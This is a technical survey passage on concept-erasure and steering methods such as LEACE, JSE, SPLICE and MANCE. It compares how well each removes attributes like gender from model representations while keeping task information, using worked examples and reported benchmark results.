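Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. LEACE and Mean Projection don't use a probe, so neither the conjecture nor Lemma 3.1 covers them. They also respond to different properties of the data than a probe does. A maximum-margin probe depends only on the examples nearest its boundary, while the cross-covariance averages over all the examples. The table shows what each responds to in two of the invented datasets above, without noise.

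| Data | Maximum-margin probe | Cross-covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups equally far from the boundary, κ = 0.9 | Gendered words only | Tilts 39 degrees toward hospital vocabulary |
| Female professors and male nurses farther away, κ = 0.5 | Tilts 27 degrees toward hospital vocabulary | Gendered words only |

The experiments varied κ, which does not appear in Lemma 3.1. The results probably reflect how the probes were trained. Kumar and colleagues used cross-entropy loss and, for the real datasets, a single pass through the data before each projection. A probe trained this way depends on all the examples, much as a covariance does, so its direction shifts when the mix of labels changes.

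LEACE should therefore also damage clean classifiers, and in theory the damage should be worse. Suppose that, within each task group, the average representation is the same for both values of the concept, as in a perfectly clean classifier. Σxz then comes entirely from the task, according to He and colleagues' formula. It points along the difference between the task groups' averages, and κ affects only its length. The length doesn't change what LEACE removes, so LEACE would delete the same direction at κ = 0.6 and at κ = 0.9 and make the task groups' averages equal. This would remove all the linear information about the task in one step, although estimation errors would make the result less exact in a small sample with κ close to 0.5.

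Under the predictive reading of the concept, losing task features would not be a mistake. If only the contradiction signal in a representation helps to predict negation, an eraser must delete that signal to prevent the prediction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) makes the same point with an example inspired by Kumar and colleagues. In its invented vocabulary, one axis holds a verb's dictionary form and another holds its number, singular or plural, and the two are strongly correlated. Deleting the number axis leaves a mutual information of 0.88 between the representation and the number, and only deleting everything would bring it to 0. The paper concludes that zero information is the wrong definition of successful erasure. Under the causal reading, which Kumar and colleagues use, losing task features is still a failure.

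Later papers have mostly accepted their diagnosis. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) starts from it and estimates the task and concept directions together. SPLICE later addressed the same problem.

The theory assumes a fixed representation in which concept and task features occupy separate coordinates. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested a nonlinear eraser and found that it did less damage to the task when representations separated these features better, as they did in more capable models. This finding is compatible with Lemma 3.1, which shows that the probe gives task features some weight but doesn't show how much. The finding also suggests that results from BERT and RoBERTa may overstate the damage in newer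 models.

A collapse is also more likely when the task has only two labels, because the concept label can then almost match the task label. Gender can reveal only a little about which of 28 professions a person has. When *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its nonlinear method on the web biographies, three types of probe predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. The same types of probe still predicted profession with 73.3% to 75.4% accuracy.

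More recent experiments use correlations already in the data instead of creating them by resampling. *MANCE* (2026) erases each of the 40 attributes in the CelebA photographs in turn, then checks the damage to the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. A method that removes everything related to the concept will damage the most correlated attributes much more. The comparison shows how much an eraser removes beyond its target, but unlike resampling, it cannot separate the effect of the correlation from other differences between the attributes.

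The closest modern counterpart of the κ experiments is He and colleagues' test of LEACE on pairs of CelebA attributes. Their formula predicts the damage to the task using only statistics computed before the erasure, and its predictions matched the measured losses across the pairs. The ordinary check on erasure applies a probe to all the photographs together. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the results of this check differed from those of a check among photographs with the same task label. In all four vision models, a probe could still detect the erased attribute among photographs with the same task label.

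## Adding a second label for what should be kept

In the two-coordinate example at κ = 0.9, most women are nurses, so it takes profession labels as well as gender labels to tell that hospital vocabulary belongs to profession. Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), a 2023 method that estimates task and concept directions together, uses the task labels to change which directions it deletes. SPLICE deletes the same directions as LEACE and uses the task labels to choose how to arrange what is left.

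### Two probes at right angles

JSE trains two logistic-regression probes at the same time, one for the concept label and one for the task label, and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal. It enforces this by subtracting from the task probe's weights their component along the concept probe's weights. The two losses count equally.

Suppose the noise in both coordinates of the example is equally strong. A gender probe trained alone would put some weight on hospital vocabulary, because it is also a clue to gender. Under the constraint, the profession probe would then have to give gendered words a negative weight, even though they are a positive sign of a nurse in these data. This would hurt the profession probe more than it helped the gender probe. The best pair therefore uses only gendered words for gender and only hospital vocabulary for profession, so JSE deletes (1, 0), which is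 the correct direction under the causal reading.

This depends on the noise being equal. If hospital vocabulary were noisier, gendered words would help the profession probe more, and the pair would rotate so that the probe could use them.

A concept can occupy several directions, so JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops. The inner loop fits a pair of probes, deletes the task probe's direction from a working copy of the representations, and fits again, until it finds no further task direction. The last concept direction is then orthogonal to every task direction found. The outer loop records this concept direction, deletes it from the representations, and looks for another. JSE finally removes only the recorded concept directions, so it also keeps the directions that neither probe used.

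Holstege and colleagues use two statistical tests to decide when to stop. A direction counts as part of the concept if a probe restricted to it predicts the concept label better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the task label. INLP uses only the first criterion, so it can delete a direction that is mainly useful for predicting the task label. Both tests compare cross-entropy losses at a 5% significance level.

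Correlated labels could distort the comparison between concept and task. At κ = 0.9 and without noise, hospital vocabulary correctly predicts everyone's profession and 90% of people's gender. JSE therefore averages the losses within each of the four combinations of gender and profession and gives each group a quarter of the weight. Female professors and male nurses then get half of the total weight instead of 10%, and under this weighting hospital vocabulary predicts gender no better than chance. When the researchers used a simple average instead, accuracy fell at high correlations on Waterbirds, one of their image datasets.

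If one label is much easier to predict than the other, directions would also look as if they belonged to the easier label. In artificial data with an easy concept label, JSE's accuracy dropped once the correlation between the features reached 0.9. Adding an offset to the comparison, estimated from the difference in loss between the first two probes, prevented the drop.

### JSE on birds, faces and sentence pairs

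Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on three real datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the concept is whether the background shows water or land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the concept is sex. In MultiNLI, the task is again to detect contradictions, but the concept is now whether the second sentence ends in two exclamation marks.

They fine-tuned an image network (ResNet50) or BERT on data with a chosen κ, applied each erasure method to the last layer, and retrained the final linear classifier. The test data had no correlation between task and concept. At κ = 0.5, the methods performed about equally well. For κ = 0.9, the table gives average accuracy followed by accuracy in the worst of the four groups.

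| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.7% / 72.4% | 78.9% / 55.3% | 74.3% / 49.7% |
| INLP | 82.0% / 71.8% | 73.0% / 57.4% | 55.0% / 48.1% |
| RLACE | 77.5% / 57.4% | 73.4% / 57.2% | 78.3% / 61.2% |
| LEACE | 78.5% / 61.1% | 73.5% / 59.6% | 79.8% / 67.6% |
| JSE | 90.4% / 87.8% | 84.9% / 74.4% | 79.9% / 63.4% |

On the images, JSE was clearly better than the other methods, all of which did worse on average than no erasure. The pattern of LEACE's errors matches the two-coordinate example, in which erasure brought the typical nurse and the typical professor close together. On Waterbirds, the classifier after LEACE was right on 61% and 79% of the images in the two common groups, where bird and background match, and on 91% and 95% in the two rare groups. Without erasure, the classifier did worse on the rare groups.

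On MultiNLI, JSE was no more accurate than LEACE on average and less accurate in the worst group. After JSE, the classifier was right on 94% and 88% of examples in the two common groups but on only 74% and 63% in the rare ones, so it probably still relied on the exclamation marks. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the task and the concept overlap in BERT's representations.

They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test on a clean classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks. Only JSE left its accuracy intact. The other methods lowered it more as κ rose.

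JSE does not make a representation linearly guarded, because a linear probe can still predict the concept label from the task features that JSE keeps. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters list JSE among several methods that give up guardedness to keep more task information. This tradeoff fits the causal reading of the concept but not the predictive one.

### When the two directions are not at right angles

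A network may learn concept and task directions that are not at right angles. Holstege and colleagues tested this case on artificial 20-dimensional data in which the two directions are 75 degrees apart. JSE still returned two directions at right angles, each slightly off the true one, so it removed a small part of the task direction and left a small part of the concept direction.

JSE still outperformed the other methods. When the concept and task directions are not at right angles, deleting the concept direction also removes some of the task direction, even if the labels are unrelated. JSE spreads the error over both directions instead of putting all of it on the task direction.

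In a small sample with a high correlation, many pairs of directions fit almost equally well, and the best-fitting pair may be wrong. More data helped JSE but made INLP worse, because INLP deletes the task features it finds to be predictive of the concept label, and a larger sample makes them easier to find.

### SPLICE and the covariance with the task

SPLICE keeps linear guardedness. It looks for a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

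PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

Σxy is the covariance between the representation and the task label, computed in the same way as Σxz. Every guarded linear eraser must meet the left-hand condition. The right-hand condition requires the covariance with the task label to stay unchanged. For a binary task, the average representations of nurses and professors then remain as far apart as before, and in the same direction.

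Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change:

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

As in LEACE, W whitens the representations and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span the directions at right angles to the whitened Σxz. The columns of V span the whitened Σxy, together with every direction at right angles to both whitened covariances. The eraser is an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant instead of at a right angle. If the two whitened covariances are at right angles, U and V span the same directions and SPLICE gives the same eraser as LEACE.

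In the example at κ = 0.9, Σxz = (1, 0.8) and Σxy = (0.8, 1). With only two coordinates, the two conditions leave no freedom, and the matrix is

P = [[−1.78, 2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]].

Each biography moves parallel to (1, 0.8) until it reaches the line through (0.8, 1). The table shows where the four groups end up without noise, written as (gendered words, hospital vocabulary).

| Group | Share of data | Before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
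|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| Women, professors | 5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) | (−4, −5) |
| Men, nurses | 5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) | (4, 5) |
| Men, professors | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (−0.44, −0.56) |

SPLICE keeps the average nurse at (0.8, 1), its position before erasure, while LEACE moves it to (0, 0.36). SPLICE does this by scaling up the small difference that survives deletion. This moves the rare groups far from where any biography started, and the mean squared change is 4.6, compared with 1.6 for LEACE. The scaling also enlarges variation unrelated to profession, making random noise in hospital vocabulary about 3.6 times as large.

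On data with κ = 0.5, the eraser fitted at κ = 0.9 also enlarges what is left of the concept. It turns the original covariance with gender, (1, 0), into (−1.78, −2.22), which is almost three times as long and has the opposite sign in its first component. The signal for profession grows too, so a retrained probe would detect gender no more easily than after LEACE. But a frozen classifier that uses hospital vocabulary would respond to gender more strongly.

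The enlargement grows with the correlation. The largest entry of P is 1/(1 − (2κ − 1)²), which is 1 at κ = 0.5, 2.8 at κ = 0.9 and 25 at κ = 0.99. At κ = 1 the two covariances are identical, so no matrix can delete one and keep the other.

### Why SPLICE cannot restore information

SPLICE has the same kernel as LEACE, so by Theorem 2 of Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, linear classifiers retrained without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions after either method.

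The proof constructs an invertible linear map between the outputs of the two projections. If the first projection sends two biographies to the same point, their representations differ by a vector in its kernel. The second projection has the same kernel, so it also sends them to the same point. With this map, any classifier on one output can be rewritten for the other. The theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum.

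In the example, a classifier that gives the hospital coordinate a weight of 1 after LEACE makes the same predictions as one with weights of total length 0.28 after SPLICE. A penalty on large weights therefore restricts the SPLICE classifier less, so it can fit the training data more closely. When the researchers reduced the penalty in their tests on the biographies, the difference between SPLICE and the other methods shrank until they could not distinguish it from zero. At least part of SPLICE's advantage after retraining therefore comes from the scale of its output, not from extra information.

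### SPLICE on biographies and toxic comments

For the web biographies, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters reduced the task to deciding whether someone is a professor. They drew 75,000 training biographies, varied κ between 0.5 and 0.9, and tested on 25,000 biographies in which being a professor was unrelated to gender. They erased gender from the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT model and retrained the final classifier with a penalty.

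As κ rose, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, on average and in the worst group. At κ = 0.9, SPLICE kept all of the squared length of Σxy, while LEACE kept 7% and SAL 0.1%. In the two-coordinate example without noise, LEACE would keep 8% and SAL 5%.

The second dataset contains toxic and non-toxic comments in English, German and French. The concept to remove is the language, which has three values, so erasing it requires removing up to two directions. At the strongest correlation, 1,500 of the 1,666 English training comments were toxic, compared with 83 of the 833 in each of the other languages. SPLICE again did better than LEACE and SAL as the correlation rose, though this experiment used only 3,334 training comments and 800 test comments.

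The advantage nearly disappears on the full set of biographies, with all 28 professions and the natural correlation. Without retraining, accuracy in predicting profession was 81.3% before erasure, 78.4% after SAL, and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLICE. After retraining, all three methods were between 81.5% and 81.6%. The researchers suggest that gender is less closely related to the 28 professions than to the artificially resampled professor label. The second label helps mainly when the correlation is strong, which is also when SPLICE enlarges the output most.

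The gap between how often the classifiers correctly recognised women's and men's professions also barely changed. It was 14.2 points before erasure and between 12.1 and 13.3 points after it, whatever the erasure method and whether or not the classifier was retrained.

### SPLICE on Llama models

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested language models without retraining them, a setting where Theorem 2 does not apply. They used 320 professions, each with a stereotype score and a factual score, and aimed to erase the stereotype score while keeping the factual one. *Plumber* has a high stereotype score for men, while *waiter* has a high factual score because the word itself refers to a man.

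They put the professions into 11 sentence openings, such as one about a plumber wanting something, and measured how much more likely the model was to continue with *he* than with *she*. They then used a regression to estimate how much each score affected these odds. They fitted the erasers on 219 professions and tested them on the other 101, choosing test prompts for which the two scores were uncorrelated. The table shows the factor by which the odds of *he* are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so a factor of 1 means no effect.

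| Model | Score | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

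All three methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE kept the strongest factual effect in every model. The paper describes reliance on factual information as increased or preserved after SPLICE, but on Llama 3 8B the factor fell from 19.02 to 13.43, a drop of 29%.

On the Llama 2 models, the factual factor rose well above its original value, so it was not preserved there either. The two-coordinate example suggests that this happened because SPLICE keeps the covariance with the task on the data used to fit it, where the two labels are correlated. On uncorrelated data, the same matrix enlarges the effect of the task label and reverses the effect of the concept. The two scores were uncorrelated in the test prompts by design, and every stereotype factor after erasure is below 1, so a more male stereotype made *he* slightly less likely. This explanation assumes that the scores were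 positively correlated among the training professions.

Applying the projections to several layers of Llama 2 7B gave less stable results. With SPLICE, the factual factor was 37.94 for the last three layers, 15.09 for the last five (close to the original 15.71), and 78.17 for the last nine. With LEACE, it was 14.30, 14.35 and 26.12 for the same sets of layers.

The Winobias test measures whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In one prompt, a mechanic gives a clerk a present because "he" has won the lottery, and the model must identify "he". The concept label records whether the right answer fits a gender stereotype, and the label to keep is the correct one of 40 professions. On two of the three Llama models, SPLICE raised accuracy more than LEACE and SAL did, mostly on prompts that contradict the stereotype. Applying SPLICE to more layers of Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy. The researchers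 suggest this may be because the projection must preserve all 40 columns of Σxy.

The enlargement is visible in an experiment on photographs. The researchers erased smiling from the raw pixels of CelebA images and kept the label for glasses, with κ = 0.9. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

### Limiting damage without a second label

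Two methods from 2026 try to protect other information without labels for it. One of them, *MANCE*, starts from the observation that the other concepts in a representation are "usually unknown". It assumes that the representations of natural inputs occupy only a small, structured part of the space, known as a manifold. It predicts that an edit that stays on the manifold will damage other concepts less than an edit that leaves the manifold but has the same effect on the target.

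MANCE trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and finds the direction to move each representation to change the probe's prediction. It then finds the representation's nearest neighbours among the unedited ones and uses principal component analysis to identify the directions in which they vary. MANCE keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions. It moves the representation along that part by at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours, then repeats the process, training a new probe every eight rounds.

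The researchers tested MANCE in 119 settings covering 13 language models, three text concepts and the 40 CelebA attributes. Adding it to INLP, LEACE and a nonlinear method consistently reduced leakage, with little harm to the control concepts. The strongest version, MANCE++, leaked less than the best earlier method, the nonlinear eraser of Akbari and colleagues, under the same limit on damage to those concepts.

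However, the manifold includes natural correlations. In the example at κ = 0.9, most of the variation runs between female nurses and male professors. A step along that line stays among natural representations but changes hospital vocabulary as well as gendered words. The constraint can prevent edits that produce unusual representations, but it cannot by itself separate gender from profession when the two vary together. MANCE++ also begins with LEACE, which deletes Σxz, including the part that comes from profession.

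*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) instead gives each value of the concept its own invertible transformation. The transformations send women's and men's representations to the same distribution, so a representation's position no longer reveals gender. Because each transformation is invertible, anyone who has the erased vector and the gender label can recover the original vector exactly. The method alternates between rotating the representations and reshaping each coordinate, separately for each group, into a standard bell curve. The first reshaping moves both groups' medians to zero, which is roughly the same as subtracting each group's average.

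Because the transformations are invertible, they can also produce counterfactuals. Mapping a woman's vector to the shared distribution and then applying the inverse of the men's transformation gives an estimate of what the vector would be if the text described a man. Saillenfest designed the method so that this mostly moves the vector along the line joining the two group averages, in keeping with evidence that language models often encode concepts as directions. But that line has the tilt described above. Its direction in the example is (1, 0.8), so changing the gender in a female nurse's vector would also remove much of its information about hospital vocabulary.

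*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* takes a related approach to preservation. It trains a decoder to reconstruct the original input from the erased vector and the concept value, which checks that the erased vector still contains all the information in the input other than the concept.

Even if the original can be recovered with the gender label, profession may not remain usable without it. Suppose we add a little noise to the example's hospital vocabulary values to spread them out, then reshape only those values so that women and men have the same distribution. Before reshaping, the lowest 10% of women's values belong to professors and the top 90% to nurses, while the lowest 90% of men's values belong to professors and the top 10% to nurses. Afterward, the middle 80% of values belong to nurses among women and professors among men. With the gender label, we can still identify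 everyone's profession, but without it the best guess is right for 60% of people.

No other method could do better on these data. If a representation is fully independent of gender, any rule based on it must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men, although 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. Its average accuracy is therefore at most 60%. This limit comes from the mix of people in the data, so adding a second label can't raise it.

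MUtE also needs a way to choose the transformation for a new text. Saillenfest fits the transformations with the true labels but chooses between them with a classifier's prediction of the concept. When the prediction is wrong, the text receives the other group's transformation. He shows that these errors prevent the groups from matching exactly, though he expects the groups to become close enough that a probe can no longer separate them. If the classifier uses hospital vocabulary as a clue to gender, the errors would fall mainly on male nurses and female professors.

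### The cost of naming what to keep

JSE and SPLICE need both labels for the same examples. Most of their evidence for separating two concepts, such as gender and profession, comes from examples with rare label combinations. In a sample of 1,000 biographies at κ = 0.9, only about 100 people are female professors or male nurses.

Anyone who has both labels could more simply give the four groups equal weight before computing Σxz. In the example, this yields (1, 0), so LEACE would delete the intended direction. As with JSE, gender would remain predictable from hospital vocabulary in the original data. Reweighting doesn't require the two directions to be at right angles, as JSE does, but it relies just as heavily on the rare groups.

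The labeled sample defines what to keep as much as what to delete. In the example, Σxy is (0.8, 1), and the first entry is 0.8 only because most nurses in the data are women. SPLICE preserves all of Σxy, so after erasure the average nurse still scores 0.8 on the coordinate for gendered words. If the profession labels contained systematic errors, SPLICE would also preserve the features correlated with those errors.

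Concepts without a label remain unprotected. If women in the biographies mention part-time work more often than men, Σxz includes that difference, and a projection that deletes Σxz removes some of the information about working hours. SPLICE restores only the covariance with profession. It may change unlabeled concepts more than LEACE does, because LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves guardedness, while SPLICE makes a larger one to protect the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters name this as a limitation and report that SPLICE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

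Listing everything worth keeping is hard when the user doesn't know what others will do with the vectors. The hospital that shares vectors computed from X-rays could label collapsed lungs to preserve that information, but a recipient might want to study a disease that nobody at the hospital thought to label. Each extra label also adds conditions that the projection must meet, which leaves less freedom to limit how much it changes everything else.

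## Testing a concept direction on data it was not estimated from

People usually apply an eraser to texts that were not used to fit it, but LEACE's guarantee covers only the texts that were. Naowarat and colleagues therefore divided their data into three non-overlapping samples, using one to estimate the concept subspace, another to train the probes and the third to test them. Earlier evaluations often used the same examples to estimate the subspace and train the probes, which guarantees that LEACE shows no leakage.

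### Four measures of a concept subspace

Erasure splits each representation into a part it deletes and a part it keeps. Naowarat and colleagues train linear probes on each part to predict the erased concept and a second concept. The table describes the four resulting measures, with gender as the erased concept and profession as the second.

| Measure | Probe predicts | Probe's input | Score | Best possible result |
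|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Gender | Concept subspace | Accuracy | As high as with the full representation |
| Leakage | Gender | Remainder | Accuracy | As low as always guessing the more common gender |
| Purity | Profession | Concept subspace | Error rate | As high as always guessing the most common profession |
| Interference | Profession | Remainder | Error rate | As low as with the full representation |

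Research on erasure usually reports only leakage and interference. Retention and purity describe the deleted part, so they matter to people who want to study a concept subspace and not just remove it.

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of estimating the subspace. Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) is an ordinary probe whose weights define the subspace. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions in which the group averages are far apart relative to the spread within groups. Centroid principal component analysis (CPCA) uses the directions spanned by the group averages, and COV uses the column space of Σxz, as SAL does. The fifth method is LEACE.

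### Two subspaces that each contain gender

The first tests used the web biographies and BERT. The table gives accuracy in predicting gender. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. The last column is for BERT models fine-tuned to predict profession, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Retention | Leakage | Leakage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 99.1% | 96.1% |
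| Random directions | 60.3% | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| MLR | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| LDA | 99.3% | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| CPCA | 99.2% | 58.2% | 66.6% |
| COV | 99.1% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 68.5% |

In the original BERT model, a probe predicts gender as well from either the MLR subspace or the LEACE subspace as from the whole representation. After we delete the MLR subspace, a new probe still predicts gender almost perfectly, but after we delete the LEACE subspace, its accuracy is close to chance.

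Deleting a direction that predicts a concept can leave the concept predictable whenever the representation records it more than once. Suppose one coordinate reflects pronouns and another reflects first names, and women average 1 on both while men average −1. The direction (1, 0) is enough to predict gender, and so is (1, 1), which joins the two group averages. Deleting (1, 0) leaves the first-name coordinate, which still predicts gender. Deleting (1, 1) leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, which averages zero for both women and men.

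High retention therefore doesn't identify a unique gender subspace. Naowarat and colleagues point out that studies of concept geometry have mostly chosen subspaces by retention, so their conclusions may not hold for another subspace that predicts the concept equally well. They recommend also measuring leakage before drawing such conclusions.

LEACE's retention matches LDA's because whitening makes it measure gender as LDA does. Its leakage is close to COV's because both subtract along the line between the group averages. The difference between measuring and subtracting hardly matters in the original BERT model, but after fine-tuning, COV's subspace predicts gender with only 72.9% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for LEACE's.

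The leakage of 58.6% is about five points above guessing, and Naowarat and colleagues call it near-optimal. They regard the 68.5% after fine-tuning as evidence of a wider generalisation problem. All three samples come from the same collection of biographies, so a difference in population cannot explain either figure. Some leakage must come from estimating the direction on a finite sample. The increase after fine-tuning may have a further cause if the researchers estimated the subspace on the same biographies they used to fine-tune BERT, because the model's representations of those texts may differ systematically from its representations of new ones.

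Interference can also depend on which concept one erases. Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error in predicting profession from 25.3% to 26.5%, while erasing profession raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Gender takes up a single direction, which is unlikely to overlap much with anything else. The 28 professions can take up 27 directions, some of which overlap with gender.

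### Speakers outside the sample

Naowarat and colleagues then tested HuBERT, a model that computes a representation for each short frame of recorded speech. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks. The two concepts were the speaker's identity and the phone, which is the speech sound in the frame and has 39 possible values. They estimated the subspaces on five hours of speech by 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on speech by 40 other people.

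Without erasure, a probe identified the speaker of 79.9% of the test frames, compared with 2.7% for always guessing the most common speaker. After LEACE was fitted on recordings of other people, a probe still identified 54.4%. When the researchers instead fitted LEACE on the recordings used to train the probes, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. LEACE had removed the differences among the people in its sample, which were not the ones that distinguished the new people.

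This may be because labels for 40 speakers give Σxz at most 39 independent columns, which span only the differences among those speakers' average representations. If none of the 40 has an unusually nasal voice, erasure may leave intact a direction for nasality that can still help identify a new speaker. Although five hours of speech contain many labeled frames, the relevant sample size for this concept is the number of speakers.

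To test this, the researchers fitted LEACE again on recordings of 1,172 speakers. With that many speaker labels, Σxz can span most of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, so they limited the erased subspace to a chosen number of dimensions. The last column shows the phone prediction error after erasing speaker information, compared with 12.2% before erasure.

| Speakers used for fitting | Dimensions deleted | Retention | Leakage | Phone error after erasure |
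|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9% | 54.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 36.6% |

With 40 dimensions deleted, using about 29 times as many speakers reduced leakage by only 15 points. Deleting more dimensions reduced it much further, but deleting 700 tripled the phone error. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that one cannot remove all linear information about the speaker without affecting phone recognition. They expect similar difficulties with any concept that has no fixed list of values, such as the identity of a face.

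Phones do have a fixed list, and LEACE transferred better to new speakers, though not fully. Phone prediction accuracy fell from 87.8% to 29.6%, but always guessing the most common phone would give 7.8%.

Users who have concept labels for the new data can avoid the transfer problem. The paper *LEACE* derives a variant for them, Oracle LEACE, which changes each representation x with label z to

x − Σxz Σzz⁺ (z − E[z]),

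where Σzz is the covariance matrix of the label's columns and E[z] is the average label. This subtracts whatever a linear regression would predict about the representation from its label. For speakers, it amounts to subtracting each person's average representation and adding back the overall average. But it needs a label for every frame, so it can't help with biographies whose subject's gender nobody has recorded.

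Testing on new data can also reveal damage that the original data does not show. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase information about which language a text is in from representations of Swiss court case summaries in German, French and Italian. Searching for the summary of the same case in another language then worked better in every comparison except one, where it was already perfect. Because LEACE might also have removed information that other tasks need, the researchers also tested on benchmarks outside their own data.

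### How a contrast set shapes the difference of means

Much recent work estimates a concept direction from two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. The difference-of-means direction is

v = m₊ − m₋,

where m₊ and m₋ are the average representations of the two sets. Mean Projection deletes this direction, but researchers mostly use it for steering, adding a multiple of it to a model's representations while the model generates text.

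Anything that differs on average between the two sets enters v. Suppose a text's representation is the sum of a part c for formal language, a part t for politics, and other parts that are equally common in both sets. If a share q₊ of the formal texts and a share q₋ of the informal ones are about politics, then

v = c + (q₊ − q₋)t.

Suppose c has length 1, t has length 3, and they are at right angles. If 90% of the formal texts and 50% of the informal ones are about politics, v = (1, 1.2), which is 50 degrees away from formality. Shares of 55% and 45% still tilt it by 17 degrees. Text length and style also tilt v if they differ on average between the sets.

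Published contrast sets often contain such differences. One of the formality pairs in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request to draft a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two requests also differ in medium and audience. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), steering the language model LLaDA toward formality produced loops of the phrase "president of the Senate". The researchers explain that the features they extracted responded to the vocabulary of one subject area instead of a formal register.

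The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. The same study describes two options, comparing sports articles with articles on all other topics or on a single one, and uses 5,000 sports articles and 5,000 business articles. The resulting features capture what distinguishes sports from business, which may differ from what distinguishes sports from politics or science.

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer an image generator by changing the representation of its text prompt. When they built an age direction from prompts that mostly paired old age with men, making a person look older also changed the person's apparent gender. They then used prompts such as "A shot of a young person" and "A shot of a old person", averaged only the representations of the words for the concept, and got a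 direction that changed gender less. They show this with images and don't measure it, and because they changed both the prompts and the averaging, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) controls its examples even more tightly. For each concept, a language model supplied 100 subjects, and the researchers put each one into two sentences that differ only at the end, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sets therefore match in topic and style. But the endings can still differ in length, as "far away" and "nearby" do, and the concept becomes whatever distinguishes those two particular endings, which has the same problems as using a single seed pair.

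### A planted topic and a proposed correction

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an unbalanced mix of topics can affect steering. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and another with about 90% of its examples from one group. A language model scored the steered texts from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

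Steering with a difference of averages scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed mix. The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length. When the researchers used the topic labels to delete that direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583.

Their own method, contrastive covariance steering, does not need topic labels. It needs examples of several concepts, and it first subtracts the average of all the concepts' averages from the target concept's average. It then looks for directions in which the target's examples vary a lot and those of the other concepts vary little. To find them, it computes

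A = S_target − r × S_others,

where each S records how far examples lie from the common centre in every direction, S_others is the average over the other concepts, and r sets how strongly to penalise variation in those concepts. The method keeps the leading eigenvectors of A and projects the difference vector onto them. With the skewed topics, it scored 0.543, and the cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071.

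The method works because the other concepts' examples also vary in topic, which shows that topic is not specific to the target. A correlate that occurs only with the target would look like part of the concept. If only the texts about nurses mentioned hospitals, the method would have no basis for removing hospital vocabulary from a nurse direction. The correction also depends on which other concepts the user supplies.

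In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split the difference of means into components. They pair each positive representation with its nearest negative one, subtract, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network expresses each difference as a combination of a few learned directions. A vector for unsafe answers included components related to rejecting requests, and removing these from the vector changed the model's behaviour. A person or another model still has to decide which components belong to the concept.

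### When the model's answer enters the direction

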